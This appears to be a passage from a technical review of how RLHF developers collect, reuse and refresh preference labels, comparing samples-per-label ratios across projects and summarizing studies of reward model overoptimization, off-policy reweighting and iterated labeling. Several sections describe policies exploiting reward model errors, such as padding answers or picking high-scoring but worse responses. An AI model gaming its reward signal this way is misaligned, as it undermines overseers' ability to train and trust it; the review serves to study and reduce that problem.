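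AI overseers can supply many more labels than people can. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers gave language models the same guidelines as their human annotators, with small changes, such as cutting the web search advice for models that could not browse. Each prompt also included up to eight labeled pairs as examples. The researchers replaced some of the weaker AI judges with newer models during the project. A set of AI labels can therefore mix the standards of several overseers, just as a human set does when the workforce changes. A repeated comparison like the one Stiennon and colleagues used would be a sensible check for this.

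Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. One reason may be that default contract terms often prohibit customers from releasing what they make with the data. Many new projects avoid the problem by using AI labels or a reward model that someone else has trained. In those projects, the number of labels behind the reward model depends on another team's budget.

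### The figures side by side

The table lists the figures that developers reported. The developers did not publish the ratios in the last column, which are calculated from their counts. "Policy samples" means the samples in one reinforcement learning run.

| Project | Overseers | Labels | Rounds | Time between rounds | Policy samples | Samples per label (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
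| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | Scale AI freelancers | 5,000 | One | Does not apply | 2,000,000 | 400 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarization | Scale AI freelancers | 60,000 | Continuous, with 20 trainings of the reward model | Continuous | 2,000,000 | 33 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Freelancers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 64,832 | Four generations of reward model | Not reported | 1,000,000 | 15 |
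| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork | About 162,000 | Two large sets, then about five weekly updates | About a week in the last phase | 506,000 prompts | 3.6, if the policy answers each prompt once |
| *Llama 2* | Human annotators | Over 1,000,000 | 14 batches, five policy versions | One week between batches | 102,400 to 204,800 (PPO only) | About 0.2 at most |
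| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Human annotators | Not reported | Six | Not reported | Not reported | Not possible |
| *HelpSteer* | About 200 annotators in the United States | 37,120 rated responses | Published as one set | Does not apply | Depends on the user | Not possible |
| Wang and colleagues | Human annotators | Over 40,000 | Published as one set | Does not apply | Depends on the user | Not possible |

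The ratio for Bai and colleagues uses only the 140,000 comparisons from before the weekly phase, because the prompt count comes from the runs that trained on those comparisons.

From 2019 to 2023, the ratio of samples to labels fell by a factor of about 160, from 33 for Ziegler's summarization runs to about 0.2 for PPO in Llama 2. The number of labels rose about 17-fold, and the number of samples in a run fell about tenfold. The drop in samples is consistent with a better starting point, since Meta applied PPO to a model that rejection sampling had already improved. InstructGPT falls between the two, with 7.7 samples per ranked prompt.

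Updates per label fell even further. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 summaries, for a total of about 15,600 updates, or 0.26 per label. Meta made eight updates per batch of 512 in a single pass, for a total of 1,600 to 3,200, or at most about 0.003 per label.

Some of this drop comes from how the table was compiled. Each of Ziegler's labels gives a preference for three pairs, so the summarization ratio is 11 instead of 33 when pairs are the unit. The Llama 2 figure also leaves out every response that the reward model scored during rejection sampling. If Meta had drawn ten responses to each of 100,000 prompts in just one round, that would add a million samples and raise the ratio from 0.2 to around 1. The true ratio for the whole project must be higher than the one in the table, but it would still be far below the 2019 ratios.

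A lower ratio doesn't mean that the labels covered the task better. Ziegler's labelers judged summaries of at most 75 tokens, all of one kind of text. Meta's million comparisons had to cover open-ended conversation on any subject, including requests for dangerous information. Anthropic's labels were spread over helpfulness and harmlessness. The number of labels for a given kind of request may have grown much less than the total, and none of these developers reports enough to check this.

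There is no equally clear trend in how often developers refresh their labels. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously in 2019, the follow-up project switched to occasional large batches, and Anthropic and Meta then collected them weekly, though Meta did not update its policy every week. Llama 3 had six rounds of unknown length.

The trend in the ratio also rests on figures from only three companies, and the last ratio in the table dates from 2023. Developers with small budgets may have had less reason to publish them, so Llama 2 could be an outlier for its time. The public label sets point against the trend, since the largest recent ones contain tens of thousands of human labels, about a twenty-fifth of Meta's total. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. If AI labels now make up most of the total, the ratio of samples to all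 labels could have kept falling while the ratio of samples to human labels rose.

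## What happens when the policy moves away from the labeled samples

In the simplest case, every label compares responses from one version of the policy, and the reward model learns to give high scores to whatever the preferred responses had in common. From the first update, the policy differs from the version that wrote those responses. It produces high-scoring kinds of response more often, then new variations on them, and eventually text that the starting policy would almost never have written. The reward model still scores every response, though no overseer has judged anything like the newest ones.

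Gao and colleagues trace the resulting loss to two main sources. One is plain error in the scores. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Choosing responses for their high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. On average, the share of each extra point of score that reflects true quality is

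Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the variance of the errors is half the variance of quality, two-thirds of each extra point of score is a real gain in quality. Simple random errors like these make the policy improve more slowly than its score suggests, but true quality still rises whenever the score does. In the experiments true quality rose and then fell, so random error can't be the whole explanation.

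Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses outside the range of the labels. In their example, if longer answers were always better among the labeled responses, the reward model learns to reward length, even past the point where it helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

Best-of-n sampling shows the same problem on a small scale. In one experiment, a policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small reward model picked the highest-scoring answer. From ten answers it picked "A sponge". From 100 it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold reward model scored the tornado sentence −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. From 30,000 answers the small model picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored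 slightly above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold score shows a clear rise and fall only when averaged over many prompts.

### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to those averages. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and let R(d) be the average gold score, with the starting policy at zero. Then

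R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a governs how quickly true quality rises at first, and b governs how strongly the gains fade with distance. The researchers link b mainly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data. They write the constants as α and β, but β already stands for the KL penalty here.

True quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak, and setting R(d) to zero gives the distance where the whole gain has disappeared.

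| Method | Distance d at the peak | True reward at the peak | Distance d at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | a/2b | a²/4b | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b) |

One of the paper's captions gives the maximum best-of-n score as α/2β, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.

The values in this example are made up to show the scale. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or roughly the best of 1,400 responses. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, reinforcement learning peaks at about d = 4.5, or 20 nats. If a better reward model lowers b by 10% in both cases, the best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 to 7.7 nats and the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 to 35. Because the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on a/b, a modest improvement in the reward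 model can let a developer train much further, and a modest overestimate of its quality can send the policy well past the peak.

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under those conditions, a developer who doubles the updates per label without collecting new labels roughly doubles the policy's distance from its labeled samples. The proportion will differ with other learning rates and algorithms.

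The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held in a run up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives that fixed this predicted long runs less well. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

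Similar curves appear without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits DPO and related methods well. A quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so the data don't favour either formula. The results suggest that the problem comes from optimizing hard against a limited set of comparisons, with or without a reward model.

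### How the number of labels moves the peak

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of labels by holding the reward model at 12 million parameters and varying the number of comparisons. More labels raised the gold score and delayed its decline. But a and b changed less smoothly with the number of labels than with the reward model's size, so the researchers gave no formula for the label count.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on guessing. Reward models trained on 2,000 labels had an average loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for a model that gives both responses a 50% chance. With so few labels, the amortization ratio hardly matters, because even a policy trained on very few samples is learning from something close to noise.

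Reusing the same labels did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no change in the gold score, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and a much better gold score. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out labels would hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through more labels or more parameters. They found weak evidence for this. If it is right, a developer with too few labels can partly compensate by using a larger reward model.

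The threshold of 2,000 may not carry over to newer models. Larger reward models did not cross it with noticeably less data. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and the researchers say it could be an artifact of their set-up. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted a single smooth curve from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp threshold. Its reward models were versions of Qwen3, a recent family of open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

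Their work also supplies the missing formula for the label count. They start from an idealized problem in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a policy must choose well using only M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. They prove that its average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

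Here p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The label term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels give no information about the rest, so the policy can at best find the best response the overseers have seen. The best of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and this bound grows very slowly with N. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

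To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues labeled pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained reward models on different numbers of labels and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0% and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. The first two curves could be told apart only with the larger reward models. With about a third of the labels randomly flipped, the fit was slightly worse but the pattern was the same.

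The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the label count. With ten times as many labels, the budget should be about 2.3 nats larger, which in best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many candidates per prompt. In this model, a developer can raise n in proportion to the number of labels, although the true gain from doing so is small.

The researchers selected among or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they did not use human labels. Their results are therefore limited evidence about text that the starting policy would rarely write. They also collected 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest label set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the apparent effect of more labels may come from having more prompts. In their theory, a label gives no information about responses outside the compared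 pairs, while real reward models generalize from one response to another. The ceiling therefore applies to the idealized problem, and the experiments are the better evidence for real models.

### Why more labels of the old kind can fail

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even an unlimited supply of labels may leave the reward model wrong about a changed policy. Their argument depends on the assumption that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the overseer's judgement exactly.

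Suppose answers get better up to 150 words and worse after that, but the reward model can only represent quality as a straight-line function of length. The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 120 words, and overseers prefer the longer ones, so the line slopes upward. A million more labels in this range would only estimate that slope more precisely. The policy then learns to write 300-word answers, which raises its scores while quality falls. Labels on answers of 200 to 400 words would have produced a line that slopes downward. No straight line fits all lengths, so the best one depends on which answers the reward model has to score.

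In general, with unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses, training finds the reward-model parameters that fit those responses best. Once the policy has been updated, it writes different responses, which other parameters would usually fit better. More labels on the starting policy's responses do not shrink this gap. From the second update onward, the policy therefore follows a slightly wrong signal, and training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited updates and unlimited labels of this kind. Statisticians call this covariate shift under a misspecified model.

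The argument shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it is. If a reward model could represent the overseer perfectly, enough old labels would suffice, because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. Large reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, so the gap could be negligible for some tasks. It should be widest when a small reward model has to imitate a much more capable overseer, as in most of these experiments.

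### Reweighting the labels

Fresh labels on the current policy's responses would close the gap, but they cost overseer time. Ackermann and colleagues instead change how much each old label counts. For a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, the weight is

w = [π(winner) · π(loser)] / [π₀(winner) · π₀(loser)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the winner and twice as likely to write the loser, the comparison counts six times. If it is half as likely to write each of them, the comparison counts a quarter. With these weights, the old labels imitate a set of labels on the current policy's responses, and retraining the reward model on them requires no new judgements.

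Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but would take far too much computation. Instead, the researchers trained the policy on 100,000 samples, computed new weights, retrained the reward model and continued for two or three stages. At each stage they also changed the KL penalty so that it held the policy near its latest version instead of the original one. Retraining after 25,000 or 50,000 samples worked less well. They suspect the cause was the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards, which they reset at each stage and which needs time to become accurate again.

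The researchers labeled 278,496 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and trained policies on Reddit summaries and short chat requests. The table gives the share of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response. "Standard" training uses a fixed reward model with PPO, except for the largest policy, which was trained with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt.

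| Task | Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Standard | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
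| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and about 3 points on chat. The first row averages three runs, and the rest are single runs. The biggest gain, for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, is partly due to a weak PPO run, since DPO reached 64.8% at that size. With GPT-4.1 nano as the overseer in place of the gold model, the smallest policy went from 57.0% to 70.4% on summaries. Retraining and reweighting added about 100 minutes to a run of roughly nine hours.

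These runs also show that training can stagnate even at a low amortization ratio. In the main summarization experiments, the standard policy trained on 300,000 samples, about 1.1 per label. It did as well as the reweighted version up to 100,000 samples, then stagnated. All the labels described the starting policy's outputs.

It is less clear that the weights themselves produced the improvement. Raw weights can be enormous, so the researchers capped the ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. This makes the largest possible weight about 1.002, and a pair must become roughly e^100 times less likely before its weight falls by a tenth. Unless the policy has moved extremely far, the reward model was retrained on labels with almost equal weights.

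A test of the method's separate parts supports this doubt about reweighting. In single runs on summaries, standard PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two-thirds of the three-stage gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from its starting point in steps. Weakening the KL penalty also helped PPO, but did not match the full method. The remaining 4 points are only a little larger than the differences between repeated runs, so the evidence that reweighting itself helps is suggestive at best.

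### The cost of reweighting in labels

Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on how far the reweighted reward model can fall short of the best one for the current policy. Their measure is the average loss on the current policy's responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

4W · 𝔑(N) + W · C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ))

N is the number of labels, W the largest weight and C the largest possible loss on one comparison. 𝔑(N) measures how easily the reward model could fit random noise in N labels, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. With enough labels the whole expression goes to zero, a guarantee the unweighted reward model doesn't have.

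The second term, which reflects chance variation in the sample, is proportional to W/√N. To keep it constant as W rises, N must grow in proportion to W². A developer who has 10,000 labels when W is 1 needs 160,000 when W is 4.

A comparison reaches a weight of 4 after very little drift, when the policy becomes twice as likely to write each of the two responses. If it becomes ten times as likely to write each of them, the weight is 100 and the bound requires 10,000 times as many labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' story task, a typical response became 22,000 times more likely. For a comparison of two such responses, the bound requires about 2 × 10^17 times as many labels, which no label budget could cover.

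The bound is a worst case, and a reward model may do much better than it guarantees. Still, it explains why the researchers had to flatten the weights. Flattening brings W close to 1, which removes the need for extra labels, but the weighted labels then no longer represent the current policy's responses, and the guarantee no longer applies. Reweighting also can't supply missing information. If none of the labeled pairs resembles what the policy now writes, larger weights only make the reward model depend on the few pairs that come closest.

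### A frozen reward that stayed accurate

A recent experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems for 100 steps of 256 samples each. The reward came from a much larger model, with about 26 billion parameters, that read each solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was correct. The researchers adjusted these probabilities with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labeled solutions from four other models, then froze the reward model and both parameters.

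The researchers withheld the correct answers from the reward model but recorded them for all 25,600 samples, so they could check it throughout the run. Its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, whereas overoptimization would have pushed it above. The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the correct answers. With random rewards it reached only 72.8%.

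The type of question probably explains much of this. A mathematical answer is right or wrong however the policy phrases its solution, and a strong model can often work out which. In Ackermann and colleagues' terms, the reward model came close to representing the overseer, so a shift in the policy's responses did little harm. Judging a summary or a chat reply involves many more qualities, and a policy can produce unusual combinations of them that nobody has labeled.

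The relative size of the models also helped. The reward model had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, while Gao and colleagues' smaller reward models had a fraction as many as their policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the gain may come from the reward model being stronger than the policy it trained. The 1,024 labels only set two numbers on top of a model that already had general training in making decisions, so the apparent ratio of 25 samples per label isn't comparable with the ratios of reward models that learned their task from labels.

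The run may also have been too short for the policy to move far enough to expose the reward model's errors. It ended at 25,600 samples, while standard PPO in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs showed no disadvantage until about 100,000, though the two settings differ too much for a direct comparison. The policy's solutions did grow from 837 tokens on average to 1,056, but training on the correct answers had almost the same effect, so the extra length doesn't look like an exploit.

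Calibration also matters less to training than whether the reward model ranks solutions correctly. The researchers' algorithm compares eight solutions to the same problem, so an error that raises or lowers all eight scores equally cancels out. A second judge built on the same underlying model had nearly twice the calibration error, but the policy trained on it still reached 75.5%, compared with 76.8% for the first judge's policy, a difference within the noise of a single run. Both judges mostly ranked the eight solutions correctly.

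The reward was less reliable on hard problems. The researchers ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, using the same frozen reward plus partial credit for the steps before the first error. The model's average probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Correct solutions received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much narrower gap than the 1 and 0 they would get if graded against a list of correct answers. The policy improved by 1.9 points on the held-out test, compared with 3.1 when trained with the correct answers. With only one run of each, the researchers cannot separate the two results statistically.

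In this case the questions had changed more than the policy had. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), also reports that many reward models, especially those that output a score without writing a critique, lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format differs from their training data. The policy on the hard problems did not seem to exploit the reward model's errors, since the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9 to 10% throughout, but that run lasted only 50 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor have tested their reward in training only on mathematics, and they name instruction following, which has no list of correct answers, as a domain still to try.

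## What fresh labels buy, and how often they are needed

A frozen reward model can last a whole run if the task has right answers or the policy changes only a little. Otherwise, the developer has to collect labels on the policy's current outputs. These fresh labels take overseer time and can delay training, so the developer needs to know how much more they help than the same number of labels collected at the start. A few experiments come close to measuring this by keeping the number of labels roughly constant and varying when overseers give them.

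### A label rate that falls during training

The earliest of these tests comes from the Atari and robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, whose agents received new labels at a falling rate. After the first 500 comparisons in each Atari game, the rate was roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. They lowered the rate in steps, once every 5 million frames, and a run lasted 50 million timesteps. If a frame is the same as a timestep, about 29% of the remaining 5,000 labels arrived in the first tenth of the run and only 4% in the last tenth. The agent played about 2,400 timesteps per label at the start and about 26,000 at the end. Some 75% of the labels had arrived by the halfway point, which is also the share that Ziegler and colleagues' formula requires for their online runs.

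For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons (175 of 700) showed an untrained policy. The labeling rate then fell by half over the first 2 million timesteps, compared with 5 million for the games. In the games, the researchers also trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first labels before the agent started learning, because they feared that an untrained reward model could teach the agent something bad that it would never unlearn.

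The labeling rate fell so steeply that, at the end of a run, the latest 3,000 labels reached back to about timestep 8 million. Training only on those labels therefore still covered more than four-fifths of the run.

The contractors worked at an uneven pace, so the real label rate only roughly followed the formula. The researchers thought this unevenness could concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the game. On one robot task, the agent progressed irregularly because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

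To test whether the later labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained other agents with all the labels collected at the start. A simulated overseer supplied 5,000 labels for each game and 700 for each robot. This gave the Atari agents 10,000 reward-model scores per label instead of about 9,100, so the amortization ratio hardly changed, but the refresh interval grew to the length of the whole run.

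These agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent met changed as it learned. An agent that plays at random loses most of its points, so its clips probably show many mistakes and very little winning play. The researchers concluded that feedback generally has to continue during training. Language models change much less during training than these agents did, so labels collected early should stay useful for longer.

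### Four rounds with a small language model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the most detailed test of repeated labeling on a language model. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public set used for simulating human feedback. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the overseer. The reward models that trained the policy had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs.

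In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The gold model chose the better response in each pair, producing 1,000 labels. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same starting network and trained a policy against it with PPO. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, falling below the starting policy's score and into negative values. By the fourth round, every method of using the labels kept the gold score positive even at large distances. One method trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round. That reward model differed from the first-round one mainly in which policy had written the labeled responses, so this is fairly direct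 evidence that fresh labels are more useful than old ones when the policy has moved a long way. Bai and colleagues' comparison of equal numbers of labels from human labelers also supports this.

Pooling the labels from every round worked better still than using only the newest ones, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. By round four, however, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. A third method drew 1,000 labels evenly from all the rounds so far, and it did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore seems to come from the larger number of labels. Pooling takes more computation, because each reward model trains on more labels, but the developer has already paid for them.

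The experiment does not include a reward model trained on 4,000 labels from the starting policy alone, so we can't tell how much of the pooled result a developer could have achieved by collecting all the labels at the start.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to preserve information from earlier rounds by combining the reward models instead of the labels. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters. With 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to pooled labels by the fourth round.

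### Restarting the policy

The starting policy for each round mattered as much as the labels. Restarting from the original policy every time was safest. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four despite fresh labels each round, while the same mixture of labels gave steady improvement when restarting from the original policy. The researchers attribute the failure to the long optimization, which had left the policy with too little variety in its responses to learn anything new.

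A compromise method started each new policy partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. The policy improved from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but the method could not fix runs that had gone badly wrong. Fresh labels seem to prevent overoptimization better than they reverse it, so a refresh is most useful before overoptimization begins.

Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite. Their policies gained from continuing in stages instead of restarting, with the KL penalty holding each stage close to the last. The two results are compatible if Ackermann and colleagues' policies had not yet collapsed when each new stage began. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.0001, a two-hundredth of the InstructGPT value, and their policies moved much further than most developers would allow. Restarting also has a drawback, because the policy has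 to relearn everything in each round, which the researchers think limits how far it can improve.

### How many samples each label supported

The paper's appendix lists 6,000 PPO steps per round, a batch size of 32, 256 "rollouts" and four passes over the data, but doesn't define a step. Three plausible readings give very different amortization ratios.

| Meaning of one PPO step | Policy samples per round | Samples per label, round one (1,000 labels) | Samples per label, round four (4,000 pooled labels) |
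|---|---|---|---|
| One update on 32 responses, with four passes over each set of 256 | 48,000 | 48 | 12 |
| 32 new responses | 192,000 | 192 | 48 |
| 256 new responses | 1,536,000 | 1,536 | 384 |

The largest figure, 1,536,000 responses per round, is unlikely. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, or under nine hours each. The policy would have had to write about 49 responses per second while the same processor also did the training.

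Under any of the readings, pooling cuts the ratio to a quarter by round four. The improvement over the rounds therefore reflects both fresher labels and more labels per policy sample, and the pooled runs don't show how much each contributed.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth regardless of the researchers' choices. The researchers also rescaled the reward model's scores and the gold scores to the same mean and spread, then measured how much the two distributions differed. In every round, the difference shrank as the policy's responses became more like those in the latest labels, then grew as further training moved them away. This happened more slowly in later rounds. A refresh therefore makes the reward model reliable for responses similar to the newly labeled ones, but further training moves the policy away from those responses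 again.

### Updating the reward model without new judgements

Generating fresh labels automatically reduces the overseer's work. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang et al., 2025) updates the policy and the reward model in turn without new human judgements. The policy first trains with DPO on pairs of its own responses that the reward model has ranked. The researchers then collect responses to the same prompts from the policy before and after this training, and label the newer response as the better one. These pseudo-labels help to train the next reward model.

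The assumption that the newer response is better fails if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. The researchers therefore discard a pair when the current reward model scores the newer response much lower than the older one. This removes some bad labels, but it cannot catch an exploit that the current reward model scores highly.

They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and divided about 60,000 prompts into three parts. They used two parts to train the policy and one to supply pairs for updating the reward model. For comparison, they trained a second policy on all three parts using iterative DPO with a fixed reward model. GPT-4 judged the results on the public tests AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for response length) and Arena-Hard.

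| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Fixed reward model, one policy update | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| Fixed reward model, three policy updates | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Mutual-Taught, one policy update | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| Mutual-Taught, two policy updates | 54.1% | 38.4% |

Some of the final gap of about 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 must come from differences between the two methods other than updating the reward model. Mutual-Taught was already almost 5 points ahead after the first policy update, when both policies had trained on the original reward model. The methods also used different learning rates, and Mutual-Taught kept only its best checkpoint from each update.

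A better test of whether the updates improved the reward model itself was to train a different policy, Mistral-7B, once with each version of the reward model, using the same method. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. This 4.8-point gain suggests that the updates did improve the reward model. Its average score on RewardBench, a test of how well a model picks the better response, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of that increase came from reasoning questions, and its chat score fell slightly.

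Shi and colleagues also found that old and new data worked best together. They mixed the new before-and-after pairs with older pairs that the original reward model had ranked in the first policy update. Without the before-and-after pairs, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. The older pairs seem to keep the reward model from losing what it had learned earlier. Like the researchers who tested four rounds on AlpacaFarm, they retrained each reward model from the same base, and when they went through the prompts a second time, they restarted the policy as well.

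### A task where refreshing did not help

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained language models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. They got the labels by running the model on both versions of the prompt. These labels can go out of date because training changes the model whose behaviour they describe.

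In most of their training, the researchers computed the labels once, from the initial model. To test this shortcut, they recomputed some of the labels during training. In the first tests, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate given answers (supervised fine-tuning) and refreshed 100 or 1,000 records every 30, 62 or 125 steps. They scored the model by how well it ranked prompt changes that altered its answers above those that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

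When the model learned to write out its likely responses before answering, it scored 0.731 without refreshed labels and 0.718 to 0.725 with them. The differences are small enough to be noise. When it learned to give only the answer, two of the six refresh settings beat the unrefreshed score of 0.667, by up to 0.026, and four did worse. Neither more frequent nor larger refreshes helped consistently. Zeng and colleagues think the model's behaviour had changed too little after about 250 steps for new labels to differ much from the old ones. Refreshing added 25% to 60% to the running time.

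The results were worse with reinforcement learning, where refreshing every 6, 12 or 23 steps lowered the score in all six settings, from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665. Refreshing 500 records at a time did more harm than refreshing 100. But on the researchers' wider benchmark of self-knowledge questions, a refreshed model did about as well as one trained on all the original labels. The researchers don't explain the drop. It may have happened because the correct answers kept changing while the model was still learning them.

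The reward in these runs came directly from the labels, without a reward model, so the policy had no reward-model errors to exploit. Preventing that exploitation is the main reason to refresh labels in RLHF. The result still suggests that recomputing labels on a fixed schedule can waste time, and may do harm, when the policy has barely changed.

### What theory says about the number of rounds

Theorists usually treat RLHF as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback only on the ones it chose. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem with a KL penalty in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that common offline methods are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the labels cover all possible prompts and responses, which no dataset can do. They prove that collecting more batches of comparisons during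 training helps, and they find the same in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model.

A simplified calculation shows why a few rounds can come close to continuous feedback. Suppose a policy trained on n labels falls short of the best policy by 1/√n on each response, and by 1 when it has no labels. The overseers label 65,536 responses, and the developer wants to keep their total shortfall small.

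| When the developer updates the policy | Total shortfall |
|---|---|
| Once, after 1,024 labels | About 3,040 |
| Four times, after 256, 4,096, 16,384 and 32,768 labels | About 1,000 |
| After every label | About 510 |

The four updates divide the work into five rounds. Each later round is much larger than the first, because a better policy can write many more responses before its errors add up. With five rounds, the total error is about twice that of continuous feedback, compared with six times for a single update. Under this kind of schedule, squaring the number of labels requires only about one more round.

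The calculation leaves out much of what makes RLHF difficult. It adds up the quality of responses written during training, but a developer mostly cares about the final policy. It also assumes that a label is equally informative whichever policy wrote the response. In a bandit problem with a few options, the learner can try them all in the first round, but a language model's best responses may be so unlikely at the start that labelers see nothing like them until several rounds of training have made them common. RLHF may therefore need more rounds than the calculation suggests.

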